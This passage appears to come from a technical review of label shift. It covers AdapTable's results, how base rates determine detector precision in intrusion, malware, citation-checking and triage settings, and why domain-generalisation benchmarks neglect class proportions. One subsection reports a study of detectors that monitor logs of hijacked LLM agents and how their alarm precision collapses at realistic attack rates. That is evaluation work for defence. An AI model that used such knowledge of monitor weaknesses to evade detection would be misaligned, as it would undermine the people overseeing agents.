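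When components were added one at a time on VLCS, the largest part of the gain came from the alignment loss, which raised accuracy from 77.5% to 79.6%. The full method reached 81.0%. None of the experiments changes the base rate while holding everything else fixed, so it isn't clear how much RC-Align helps with label shift itself. Its gains show that aligning features by class can help without target data.

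### Adjusting to unlabelled target data

AdapTable, the method that Kim and colleagues designed for tabular data, adjusts a trained model's predictions and leaves the model itself alone. It therefore works with tree-based programs such as CatBoost as well as with neural networks. It needs the source base rate and unlabelled target cases, which it handles in batches of 64, in three steps:

1. It recalibrates each prediction. A small network, which Kim and colleagues train beforehand, looks at how the batch's features differ from the source averages and sets how far to soften or sharpen each case's probability.
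2. It estimates the target base rate from the current batch, with a small contribution from earlier batches.
3. It adjusts each recalibrated probability to the estimated base rate, then averages the adjusted and unadjusted versions, which limits the damage from a bad estimate.

The table gives macro F1 scores, in percent, on six TableShift tasks before and after AdapTable. The tasks are ordered by the neural network's gain.

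| Task | Source base rate | Absolute Δ (points) | Neural network | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO HELOC | 25.5% | 31.4 | 38.2 → 64.5 | 51.7 → 65.4 |
| Childhood Lead | 2.9% | 5.1 | 47.9 → 60.9 | 47.9 → 61.7 |
| Diabetes | 12.7% | 4.7 | 55.5 → 68.3 | 59.3 → 62.5 |
| ICU Hospital Mortality | 8.5% | 3.9 | 58.1 → 65.4 | 59.8 → 64.8 |
| Hospital Readmission | 41.6% | 7.8 | 60.2 → 61.7 | 61.8 → 62.5 |
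| Voting | 80.4% | 5.0 | 77.3 → 78.6 | 76.8 → 78.6 |

Six other methods that adapt a neural network to unlabelled target data barely improved its performance on these tasks or made it worse. On HELOC, two of them, SAR and LAME, reduced the network's macro F1 to 30.1%, the score it would get by answering "no" every time.

HELOC has a very large base-rate difference, so AdapTable's gain there is what one would expect from correcting label shift. But CatBoost's balanced accuracy on HELOC rose only from 65.4% to 65.5%. AdapTable changed the balance between the two kinds of error, which raised macro F1, but it did not make the model better at telling good borrowers from bad ones.

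The other gains don't follow the size of the shift. Hospital Readmission has the second-largest difference in base rates but almost the smallest gain. The gains are large where positives are rare in the source and an ordinary model therefore seldom predicts one. In Childhood Lead, the true change in the base rate multiplies the odds of a positive by 2.9. That would raise a child's chance from 15% to 34%, but the prediction would still be negative. A correct adjustment would therefore rarely change a decision, yet AdapTable raised balanced accuracy from 50.0% to 69.2%.

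The way AdapTable estimates the base rate may explain this. The main part of the estimate divides each predicted probability by the source share of its class, rescales the results to sum to one, and averages them over the batch. This is the same as one round of expectation-maximisation starting from a base rate of 50%, so the result is biased towards 50%. If the base rate in the toy population stayed at 20%, this part of the estimate would be 35%, and the method would flag more people because it was adjusting for a rise that had not happened.

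Some of AdapTable's gain therefore probably needs no target data. A developer could flag every case whose predicted probability is above the source base rate instead of above 50%, which also treats the classes as equally common and requires only source data. The main comparison by Kim and colleagues includes models with and without the full method but not this rule, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from the unlabelled target cases.

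A method that leans towards 50% also has an advantage on the six tasks, because the target's base rate is closer to 50% than the source's in all of them. When a condition becomes rarer, the same lean produces extra false alarms. In the blood-test example, treating the classes as equally common when only 5% of people are ill gives 84% accuracy, compared with 96% with the right threshold. Unlabelled target cases are most useful in that situation, because the source data don't show which way the base rate will move.

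## What does a changed base rate do to detectors of rare events?

When a condition becomes rarer, a detector raises about as many false alarms as before but far fewer correct ones. Nearly all its alarms can then be false, even though its TPR, FPR and accuracy look as good as before. This affects any system that searches many ordinary cases for a few unusual ones, such as network attacks, malicious apps or fabricated references in scientific papers. Developers often test these systems on data in which positives are far more common than in real use, so a large label shift occurs when the systems are deployed.

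### From TPR and FPR to precision

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. In a domain with base rate π, correctly flagged positives make up a share π · TPR of all cases, and wrongly flagged negatives make up (1 − π) · FPR. Therefore

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

Suppose a detector has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.01. The table shows its results on a million cases at different base rates, assuming pure label shift, which leaves the TPR and FPR unchanged.

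| Base rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 0.99 | 94.5% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 0.91 | 98.1% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 0.48 | 98.9% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 0.08 | 99.0% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.009 | 99.0% |

When the base rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, the number of false alarms hardly changes, but the number of correct alarms falls from 9,000 to 90. The detector then raises 111 false alarms for every correct one. Its accuracy goes up slightly, and its AUROC stays the same.

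The base-rate difference Δ also fails to show the problem. When the base rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, Δ is 0.99 percentage points, and its square is about a third of the smallest Δ_y in TableShift. A fall of the same size from a base rate of 50% would lower precision by less than 0.001.

The formula is easier to interpret in terms of odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR

The odds that an alarm is correct are the base-rate odds multiplied by the ratio of TPR to FPR. If the base rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, the base-rate odds are divided by 101, and so are the odds that an alarm is correct. For a rare class, a ratio is therefore a better measure of label shift than Δ for judging how far to trust an alarm or how much checking each true case will require.

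Improving the TPR does little for precision when positives are rare. At a base rate of 0.01% and an FPR of 1%, raising the TPR from 0.9 to 1 would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%. With the TPR at 0.9, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.009% for half the alarms to be correct.

*How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2026) repeats an extreme example from a 2020 paper. A program that looks for texts in a rare language has 99% precision and 99% recall (the TPR) on balanced test data. Someone runs it on 100 billion web documents, of which 10,000 are in that language. It finds 9,900 of them, but with an FPR of 0.01% it also flags 10 million others, so only about one flagged document in 1,000 is correct. The example understates the problem, because 99% precision on balanced data implies an FPR of 1%, which would produce a billion false alarms.

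### Intrusion detection

The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to ignore base rates when judging evidence. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of ill people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

Axelsson applied the same reasoning to software that detects break-ins on a computer network. He imagined a small network with a single security officer who checks the alarms. The network logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. A detector with an FPR of 0.001% raises about one false alarm a day. If it catches every intrusion, its precision is 66%, and if it catches only 70% of them, its precision is still 58%. But with an FPR of 0.1%, there are 100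 false alarms a day and at most two correct ones, so precision is at most 2%.

When Axelsson compared these requirements with published test results, several systems had FPRs 10 to 1,000 times too high. Systems that flagged unusual behaviour did worst, while some that looked for known attack patterns came close to the requirement. The base rate is his own assumption, and he found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate. Research on industrial control rooms suggested that most operators would stop trusting a system well before half its alarms were false.

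Such a low FPR is also hard to verify. If a detector raises no false alarms in n harmless events, the 95% upper limit on its FPR is roughly 3/n, so showing that the FPR is below 0.001% takes about 300,000 harmless events with no false alarms. Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would log more activity without a matching rise in intrusions.

### Malware tests with too much malware

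Reporting precision doesn't help if the test data have the wrong base rate. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) found this problem in research on malicious Android apps, where published F1 scores had reached 0.99. Estimates of the real share of malware among Android apps ranged from 6% to 18.8%, but one well-known detector, MaMaDroid, got its best score on data that were 86% malware.

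Pendlebury and colleagues collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, and retested MaMaDroid and another detector, Drebin. When they removed harmless apps from the test data to raise the share of malware, recall stayed the same and precision rose, as the formula predicts.

Researchers often split data at random, which lets a detector train on apps newer than the ones it has to judge. Pendlebury and colleagues also compared a random split with training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from the next two years. The table gives F1 scores with the same share of malware in training and testing. The last column gives the score of a program that flags every app.

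| Share of malware | Test apps | Drebin | MaMaDroid | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Random split | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 90% | Later than training apps | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 10% | Random split | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 10% | Later than training apps | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

Testing on later apps lowers the detectors' scores by only 0.04 and 0.01 with 90% malware, but by 0.33 and 0.51 with 10% malware. The unrealistic 90% base rate therefore also hid the detectors' poor performance on new apps. At that base rate, their scores were about the same as those of a program that flags every app.

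Pendlebury and colleagues conclude that the share of malware in the test data must match the share in real use, while developers may adjust the share in the training data. A detector trained on a larger share of malware catches more of it but also raises more false alarms. The detector Drebin scored 0.45 on the realistic test when 90% of its training apps were malware, compared with 0.58 when 10% were. According to the extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), even retraining may not keep a detector's performance steady over time.

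### One detector on three pools

Few researchers can measure how precision changes in real use, because they rarely know which alarms were false. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) use a detector that scans the price of S&P 500 futures, contracts based on a US share index, for sudden moves that might mark an economic announcement. They could identify the false alarms because official records show when the announcements happened. They ran the detector on three pools of candidate times.

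| Pool | Candidates | Base rate | Flagged | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meeting dates | 140 | 100% | 126 | 126 | 1.000 |
| First Fridays of the month (jobs reports) | 200 | 82% | 122 | 111 | 0.910 |
| Business days 6 to 16 (inflation reports) | 1,569 | 10.5% | 596 | 109 | 0.183 |

Someone who had checked the detector only on the meeting dates and first Fridays would have expected a precision of 0.955, the average of its precision on those two sets of dates. Its precision on the inflation dates was 0.183, compared with the 0.177 given by the formula.

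Huang and colleagues' calculation used the TPR measured on the inflation dates (66%), which a user without labels wouldn't know. The average TPR from the other two pools (79%) gives 0.20, so the formula would still have been a good guide.

The FPR is hard to estimate from a pool with few negatives, and a pool with only positives gives a precision of 1 whatever the FPR is. The first Fridays included just 36 dates without an announcement, and the detector flagged 11 of them. The 95% interval for the FPR therefore runs from about 16% to 48%, which implies a precision between 14% and 33% on the inflation dates. That range is too wide for an exact forecast, but it would have been enough to show that precision would be low.

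The true false positive rate was about 36% because of a programming error. The detector was meant to flag price moves larger than ten standard deviations, but it compared two-minute moves with the standard deviation of one-second moves. Two-minute moves are about 11 times as large, so the real threshold was about 0.9 standard deviations of a two-minute move. In a simulation with a base rate of 2%, the faulty detector had a precision of 0.053, compared with 0.882 for a correctly scaled one. The high precision in the other two pools had hidden the error.

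False alarms also affect research that treats a detector's output as data. On one measure of how fast prices react, the average move in five seconds, the detected events showed a weaker reaction than the official ones (0.48 hundredths of a percent compared with 0.79). They showed a stronger reaction when that move was divided by its size two hours later (0.082 compared with 0.068). A researcher therefore can't assume that false positives only make an effect look smaller. The study covers one kind of detector and one financial instrument, so its error rates won't apply elsewhere.

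### Tools that check citations

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests how well language models and other tools recognise fabricated or incorrect references. About 54% of the references in its main test set are bad. Nobody knows the share in real papers, but the paper gives about 2% as a realistic figure. The table shows results for five of the tools, one of which only checks whether a reference's DOI, the standard identifier for publications, exists. The precision figures come from the formula.

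| Tool | TPR | FPR | TPR ÷ FPR | Precision at a 54% base rate | Precision at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 9.5 | 92% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 5.9 | 87% | 11% |
| DOI check | 21.8% | 4.3% | 5.1 | 86% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 2.0 | 71% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 1.3 | 61% | 3% |

At a base rate of 2%, 24 of every 25 references that GPT-5.1 flags are fine. Each flag is in effect an accusation against an author, and a person has to check it.

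The tools rank in the same order by precision at both base rates. This always happens when the TPR and FPR stay fixed, because a change in the base rate multiplies the odds that a flag is correct by the same factor for every tool. A ranking from a test set with many bad references therefore also holds for real papers, although each tool's precision changes.

Rankings by other metrics may change with the base rate. On the test set, GPT-5.1 has a higher F1 score than Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.77 to 0.63. At a base rate of 2%, the formula gives F1 scores of 0.08 for GPT-5.1 and 0.24 for Gemini. Someone who chose a tool by its F1 score on the test set would pick the one with the lower F1 score on real papers.

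These results assume that error rates stay the same on real papers, which isn't always true. On papers published after most of the models' training data ended, GPT-5.1's FPR rose from 41% to 76%. If its TPR stayed the same, its precision at a 2% base rate would fall from 4% to about 2%. The FPRs of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely changed, so this kind of shift can also change the ranking.

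Lowering the false positive rate helps most. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger built a program that compares references with publication databases and passes only the undecided ones to a language model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, it caught 99% of bad references with a false positive rate of 3.7%, which gives a precision of 35% at a 2% base rate. They treat this performance as an upper limit because they developed the program alongside the benchmark.

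Precision also depends heavily on the assumed base rate. Claude Opus 4.7's precision is 3% if 0.5% of references are bad and 72% if 30% are. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) therefore recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates. In the paper's field, fraud by fake video and voice calls, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and lets through 99.9% of honest calls has a precision of only 47.4% if one call in 1,000 is an attack.

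### Detectors of hijacked AI agents

An attacker can sometimes take control of an AI agent, which is a language model that carries out tasks using software tools. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines eleven evaluations of programs that check records of agents' actions for signs of hijacking. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases in each evaluation, and none of the evaluations varied its share.

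Abbasi and colleagues then tested several detectors on 831 hijacked sessions and 825 others, with thresholds set on the training data to catch 80% of attacks. The table gives the precision of two of them, a logistic regression and a neural network that reads the session as a sequence. Their AUROCs, 0.88 and 0.94, do not depend on the base rate.

| Share of sessions hijacked | Logistic regression | Neural network |
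|---|---|---|
| 50% (the test data) | 80% | 94% |
| 10% | 31% | 63% |
| 2% | 7.6% | 24% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.5% |

At a 2% attack rate, the logistic regression raises 12 false alerts for every correct one. The neural network has much better precision, but it detects only 68% of attacks in the test data.

Precision also depends on which harmless sessions the detector sees. Some harmless sessions in the test data are ordinary, and others are easy to mistake for attacks. At a 2% attack rate, the logistic regression's precision is 11.7% if all the harmless sessions are ordinary, 7.6% with the test mixture, and 3.9% if all of them are easy to mistake for attacks. Halving the base rate would lower precision about as much as going from the test mixture to only the easily mistaken sessions. Changing the mix of harmless sessions changes p(x|y) for the negatives, so it isn't pure label shift, and a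 user who corrects only for the base rate will miss its effect on precision.

Another detector, which reads the full text of each session, raised no false alerts on the 825 harmless sessions. Abbasi and colleagues attribute this to patterns left by how the test data were generated. Even without such patterns, a detector with an FPR of about 0.4% could raise no false alerts on 825 sessions. At that FPR, precision could be as low as 77% if 2% of sessions were attacks, and below 2% if one in 10,000 were.

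### Patients cleared without review

A system can also fail on the cases it doesn't flag. Conformal prediction gives each patient a set of possible outcomes, using a threshold meant to keep the true outcome in the set for, say, 90% of patients. Conformal triage turns these sets into decisions about patients. If a set contains only the good outcome, the system clears the patient without human review.

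*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests conformal triage under a changed base rate, using data from 123 lung-cancer patients, of whom 28 (22.8%) died within two years. The models were developed on another group of patients with a higher death rate. In each of 200 random splits, the researchers used 31 patients to adjust the predictions to the new base rate, 31 to set the threshold and 61 to evaluate the result.

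Without the adjustment, the system based on clinical data sent every patient for review. With it, the review rate fell to 42.5%, but the system cleared 39% of the patients who went on to die. The usual quality measure, the share of patients whose set contained the true outcome, did not reveal this problem because it barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.0%.

The 90% guarantee applies to all patients together, so the errors can fall mainly on the smaller group. If 22.8% of patients die, the system can leave death out of the set for up to 44% of those who die and still meet the guarantee. If 10% or fewer die, it can leave death out for all of those who die.

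The results come from one small group of past patients and varied widely between splits. The adjustment made almost no difference for a second model, which was based on features of medical scans. Li, Liu and colleagues don't assume pure label shift, so the dangerous clearances may not be due to the change in base rate alone.

They also tried setting a separate threshold for each outcome. The clinical system then cleared only 1.7% of the patients who died, but it sent 95.6% of all patients for review. Setting a 90% threshold for deaths requires a sample with at least nine deaths, and a sample of 31 patients contains about seven on average. At a base rate of 1%, a hospital would need to follow about 900 patients to expect nine deaths.

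## Why do studies of out-of-distribution generalisation give label shift little attention?

In an appendix to the TableShift paper, Gardner and colleagues write that label shift is perhaps the easiest kind of shift to estimate, yet it "receives surprisingly little attention" in research on domain shift. They cite nothing to support this. The claim that label shift gets little attention is wrong for machine learning in general, because researchers have studied it for decades under several names. The claim is much closer to the truth for domain generalisation, where researchers train models for domains from which they have no data.

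### Is the claim true?

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) observe in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* that most domain generalisation algorithms "simply ignore the label shift issue". Garg and colleagues found little or no change in class proportions in most domain adaptation benchmarks. Yeom and colleagues (2026), citing a 2022 survey, write that most earlier work on domain generalisation assumes fixed class proportions.

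These remarks are impressions, because none of the four groups counted how many papers measure or model label shift. The most convincing remark comes from Galstyan and colleagues, who were explaining a limitation of their own analysis, which assumes that every domain has the same class proportions. The other three groups had a reason to call label shift neglected, because each was presenting something new on the subject (a measure, a benchmark or a training method).

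Plenty of evidence also counts against the broad claim that label shift is neglected. Garg and colleagues' own review of earlier work lists seven papers on pure label shift, five on covariate shift, and another nine on domains in which p(y) and p(x|y) change together. Epidemiologists have had the Rogan–Gladen estimator since 1978, and quantification researchers have their own competition and software library.

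Yeom and colleagues describe work by Yang and colleagues (2022) on long-tailed data, in which a few classes have most of the examples and many have very few. The domains in this data differ in both class proportions (label shift) and the appearance of each class. Yang and colleagues found that handling the imbalance also improved results on standard domain generalisation benchmarks, which suggests that those benchmarks contain differences in class proportions that other researchers had overlooked.

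How much attention researchers pay to label shift depends mostly on whether they have data from the target. Galstyan and colleagues point out that researchers who study label shift assume access to the test domain and study how to adapt to it. To their knowledge, nobody had explored robustness to an unknown label shift, even with p(x|y) fixed. This claim is slightly too strong, because the method that searches for the worst mix of classes, which Gardner and colleagues later tested, dates from 2020, but such methods are rare.

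Research on domain adaptation has given label shift some attention. Theorists in the field have known since at least 2019 that a difference in base rates can make methods that align features fail. Yet according to Garg and colleagues, researchers kept testing new methods mainly on benchmarks with hardly any label shift. The neglect is therefore greatest in domain generalisation and in the benchmarks that both fields use.

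### What four benchmarks do with class proportions

Four benchmark papers show how this works in practice:

- Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compare training methods on seven image datasets, using a testbed called DomainBed.
- Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Wilds*, collect ten datasets with shifts from real applications, such as new hospitals or new wildlife cameras.
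- Ye, Li and colleagues, in *OoD-Bench*, measure the kinds of shift in existing image datasets.
- Vaseqi and Clark (2026), in *Ego4OOD*, build a benchmark from videos that people in eight locations filmed with cameras they were wearing.

| Benchmark | Reports class proportions by domain? | Balances the classes? | Assumes equal proportions? | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainBed | Not in its description of the datasets | In effect, for Rotated MNIST | No | Accuracy |
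| WILDS | Exactly for Camelyon17 and RxRx1, in words for iWildCam | Yes for Camelyon17 and RxRx1, no for iWildCam | No | Varies by dataset |
| OoD-Bench | Not in its main text | Suggests reweighting | Yes | Accuracy |
| Ego4OOD | No, only totals by activity and by location | No | No, but measures only covariate shift | Accuracy |

WILDS treats class proportions differently from one dataset to the next. Camelyon17 contains small patches of tissue images from five Dutch hospitals, and the task is to say whether a patch contains tumour. Such data are usually very unbalanced, so Koh and colleagues kept nearly all the tumour patches and drew an equal number of normal patches for each hospital. This gives every hospital a base rate of 50% and removes any real difference in tumour rates. They say they balanced the classes to make average accuracy a reasonable measure. In RxRx1, where the task is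 to recognise which of 1,139 treatments a group of cells received, each training batch contains one sample per class, so the class proportions are again identical.

iWildCam, by contrast, has a large label shift. It contains photographs of 182 animal species, and the domains are camera traps, which take a picture when something moves. Each camera has its own mix of species and its own share of empty pictures. Koh and colleagues discuss this openly. They tested an ordinary model on two sets of cameras that it had not seen in training, and it was 62.7% accurate on one and 71.6% on the other. They attribute the difference partly to class balance, including the share of empty pictures. Macro F1, their main measure, went the other way, from 37.4% to 31.0%. So a researcher can't tell which set of cameras was harder without choosing a metric.

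Koh and colleagues also retrained the model with equal weight on every species, and its macro F1 on the test cameras fell from 31.0% to 26.2%. This tested one simple remedy, not correction for label shift, which would adjust the model to each camera's mix of species.

Garg and colleagues name WILDS among the benchmarks with little or no label shift. This is true of Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset they used in their experiments, but not of iWildCam, a WILDS dataset they did not use.

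DomainBed also contains both kinds of dataset. In Rotated MNIST, each domain consists of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. The usual version builds every domain from the same 1,000 digits, so the class proportions are identical. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz instead divide all the digits evenly among the domains, so the proportions should differ only by chance. Terra Incognita, by contrast, is a set of camera-trap photographs. Koh and colleagues cite the researchers who collected it as observing that the relative frequency of animals varies drastically between cameras.

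Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the domain changes the images but probably not the correct label for a given image. This is an assumption about p(y|x), and it does not determine whether some labels are more common in one domain than in another.

Ye and colleagues do assume equal label distributions, and their definitions need this assumption. They divide shifts into two kinds. Diversity shift comes from features that occur in only one of the two domains, as when a model trains on photographs and meets cartoons. Correlation shift comes from features that occur in both but go with different labels. In Colored MNIST, for example, a digit's colour predicts its label in training, and the relation reverses in the test data. For a feature z with distributions p and q in the two domains, correlation shift is

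D_cor = ½ ∫ √(p(z)q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

taken over the features that occur in both domains and whose relation to the label changes. It ranges from 0 to 1.

If base rates differ, p(y|z) changes for every feature that carries information about the label, even under pure label shift. In the toy population, where the base rate rises from 20% to 50% and the classifier's flag is the only feature, D_cor would be about 0.16, although the features are distributed as before within each group, ill and healthy. D_cor would therefore make a real symptom look like a misleading correlation. Ye and colleagues say in a footnote that they are not ignoring label shift, because reweighting the samples can make a dataset fit their assumption of equal base rates.

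Reweighting protects their measure of shift, but they compare training methods by accuracy. They tested 15 specialised methods against ordinary training on several datasets, including Camelyon17 and Terra Incognita. On Camelyon17, where every hospital has the same base rate, ten of the 15 beat ordinary training by more than ordinary training's margin of error, though the best gain was only 0.8 points. On Terra Incognita, 12 of the 15 did worse than ordinary training. DANN lost 3.1 points, and CORAL and MMD, which also align features, each lost 4.3.

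The theory of invariant features predicts that pattern if base rates differ between cameras. But the pattern is weak evidence, because the two datasets also differ in number of classes, amount of data and how the domains look. Only resampling Terra Incognita to equal class proportions and repeating the comparison would show how much of the loss comes from label shift.

In Ego4OOD, the most recent of the four, Vaseqi and Clark define label shift, which they call "prior shift", and give an example from their data. Videos from Hyderabad in India contain a high proportion of food preparation, so a model trained on the other seven locations is tested there on a different mix of activities. However, Vaseqi and Clark measure only covariate shift. Their charts count the 20,096 clips by activity and by location separately, so a reader can't work out how common each activity is in India.

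Their covariate shift score probably includes some label shift as well. To calculate it, they sort all clips into clusters by their features, replace each clip with the centre of its cluster, and average the centres for each location. The score depends on how far a location's average is from the others. But the average of a location's clips depends on what people there are doing. With two activities, pure label shift would move the average by

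mean_T − mean_S = Δ × (mean of positives − mean of negatives)

even if every activity looked the same everywhere. India has the highest score, 6.78, compared with 5.90 for the next location. Vaseqi and Clark attribute this to the look of Indian kitchens, which may well be part of the reason, but the large share of cooking could be another part.

Locations with higher scores tend to have lower accuracy. For the best method that Vaseqi and Clark tested, the rank correlation between score and accuracy across the eight locations is about −0.7. Because the score mixes appearance with class proportions, this correlation doesn't show which of them makes a location difficult. Vaseqi and Clark also define averages for each activity within each location, and a score built from those would hold the activity fixed.

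### Reasons for the neglect

Researchers have stated some of the reasons themselves. Others are inferences from how the field works, and these deserve less confidence.

The best-documented reason is the lack of target data. Gardner and colleagues state that in their setting the change in p(y) is unknown and there are no unlabelled target cases, so a developer has no data for correcting the shift.

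This explains why there are few methods, but not why so few papers report the shift. A benchmark's creators have labels for every test domain because they need them to score the models. They could publish each domain's class proportions in a small table without giving the models this information. Gardner and colleagues did this for TableShift.

Galstyan and colleagues give a different reason: label shift makes error analysis "extremely complicated". With many domains, class proportions can differ among the training domains, between one training domain and one test domain, and between all the training data and all the test data. iWildCam has all three kinds of difference. Label shift can also raise or lower accuracy. If the test domain has more examples of easy classes, the error may be low enough to hide the harm from a change in appearance.

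Their own method of analysis illustrates the difficulty. They measure four error rates to find out which part of a trained network fails in a new domain. We can calculate the same rates for the hypothetical blood test when pure label shift raises the share of ill people from 20% to 50%.

| Name of the error rate | What it measures here | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Training set underfitting | Error of the trained rule in the source | 11.2% |
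| Test set inseparability | Lowest error that any threshold reaches in the target | 15.9% |
| Training-test misalignment | Target error of the best single threshold for both domains together | 17.0% |
| Classifier non-invariance | Error of the trained rule in the target | 21.2% |

The blood test works equally well in both domains, and only the proportion of ill people has changed. But each rate is higher than the one before, so each failure seems to account for part of the 10-point loss. A researcher might conclude that the features separate ill from healthy people less well in the target and are also misaligned between the domains. If 5% of the target population were ill instead, the trained rule's error would fall to 6.2%, and the model would seem to do better in the new domain than in the old one. Assuming equal class proportions removes this problem, which is a good reason to make the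 assumption in a study of features, but the results then don't cover domains where the proportions differ.

A third reason is that the field grew out of problems caused by changes in appearance. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz open their paper with self-driving cars that fail in different light or weather, and with classifiers that rely on texture or background. Four of the nine methods in DomainBed match the distribution of features across domains, and one of these, C-DANN, does so within each class. Another method gives more weight to domains with larger errors, but none of the nine adjusts for class proportions. The focus on appearance is well documented. It probably contributed to the neglect of label shift, but that is an inference.

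This focus also affects what researchers look for in a benchmark. Vaseqi and Clark cite earlier work on the NICO++ benchmark for the view that the most informative benchmarks combine a large covariate shift with little concept shift. These criteria do not include label shift. Vaseqi and Clark also propose a numerical measure of concept shift as future work. Label shift would be easier to measure, since that requires only counting the labels.

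Garg and colleagues argue that benchmarks with little label shift have produced methods that do well on those benchmarks but tend to break when p(y) changes. Researchers choose methods by their scores, and handling label shift doesn't improve a method's score on a benchmark without it. This argument is convincing for Camelyon17 and Rotated MNIST. But Terra Incognita and iWildCam are standard datasets with large differences in class proportions, so the lack of suitable data can't be the whole explanation.

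Many researchers may also regard label shift as a solved problem, judging by how they describe it. Garg and colleagues write that principled methods with strong guarantees exist for pure label shift, provided that the target contains only kinds of cases also found in the source. A researcher looking for an open problem would naturally look elsewhere. However, the guarantees depend on p(x|y) staying fixed, and it can change. Garg and colleagues give the example of the COVID-19 epidemic, when the share of people who tested positive changed, but so did treatments, the age of those infected and the virus itself.

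Another inferred reason is that much of the work on label shift happens in a separate field, quantification. Lipton and colleagues learned of earlier versions of their estimator only after submitting their paper. Garg and colleagues list seven papers on label shift, but none by George Forman, who named the field of quantification. Someone who searches for "label shift" may also miss work that calls it "prior shift", as Vaseqi and Clark do, or "prevalence shift", as doctors do.

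Finally, some metrics hide label shift. Loza and colleagues compared models by AUROC, which a change in the base rate alone can't affect. For CivilComments, a WILDS dataset of online comments, Koh and colleagues score a model by its lowest TPR or TNR over eight demographic groups, which also doesn't depend on the base rate in each group. This explains little of the neglect in image research, though, because DomainBed, OoD-Bench and Ego4OOD all use accuracy, which depends on class proportions.

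### The case for leaving label shift out

Some of the neglect is deliberate and reasonable. Much research on domain generalisation tests whether a model has learned features that still work in a new domain. A developer who learns the new base rate can correct for pure label shift by moving a threshold, without changing the features. If a benchmark included a large label shift, a method might score better because its threshold happened to suit the target rather than because its features transferred better.

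Camelyon17 shows the advantage of a separate test. Koh and colleagues' ordinary model was 93.2% accurate on held-out patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% accurate on patches from a new hospital. Both sets are half tumour and half normal, so a change in the base rate can't explain any of the 22.9-point loss. When they moved one of the new hospital's ten slides into the training data, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. They conclude that the model did worse on the new hospital's patches because they were unfamiliar, not because they were harder. The size of the loss depends on the model, however. Ye and colleagues started from a network already trained on a large collection of photographs and reached 94.7% on Camelyon17.

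Koh and colleagues argue that comparing source accuracy with target accuracy can overstate the effect of a shift, because the target may be harder for any model. For example, heads of wheat are harder to find in photographs of fields where the wheat grows more densely. Koh and colleagues prefer to compare the model with one trained on data from the target, testing both on the same data.

For the blood test, the trained rule's error rises by 10 points, but it is only 5.3 points above the 15.9% error of the best rule for the target. By Koh and colleagues' standard, only those 5.3 points are a loss from the shift. The other 4.7 points arise because an even mix of ill and healthy people is harder to classify than a mostly healthy group.

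The same standard would change the results of TableShift. On Childhood Lead, XGBoost answered "no" for every child. A model trained on the low-income children in the target would probably also answer "no" nearly every time, with about the same accuracy. The 5.1-point gap would then almost vanish, and the task would not qualify for a benchmark like WILDS. On the home-equity credit task, answering "yes" for everyone would be right for 56.9% of the target, compared with XGBoost's 43.1%, so at least 14 points of the 31-point gap would still count as a loss from the shift.

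Koh and colleagues applied this reasoning to a dataset they decided to leave out. It records pedestrians whom New York police stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon, and the task is to predict whether they had one. The Black people whom police stopped were less likely to have a weapon than the white people they stopped, so the base rate differed by race. Models performed very differently across race groups and locations. But training specifically on the groups with the worst results didn't reduce the disparities, so Koh and colleagues concluded that distribution shift was not the cause. They suggested that the data are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing.

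So there are sound reasons to study features with class proportions held equal. The defence has three limits, though.

One reason is that correcting for label shift by moving a threshold requires knowing where to move it. Ye and colleagues can reweight a benchmark because they have the labels of the test data. A hospital that installs a model has no such labels on the first day, and domain generalisation assumes that no data from its patients is available at all. A benchmark that removes label shift for this reason leaves out a problem that the developer can't yet solve.

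A new threshold also can't always correct for label shift. When base rates differ, methods that align features can discard the information that separates the classes, and no threshold can recover it. Testing such a method only on balanced data would hide this weakness in the learned features.

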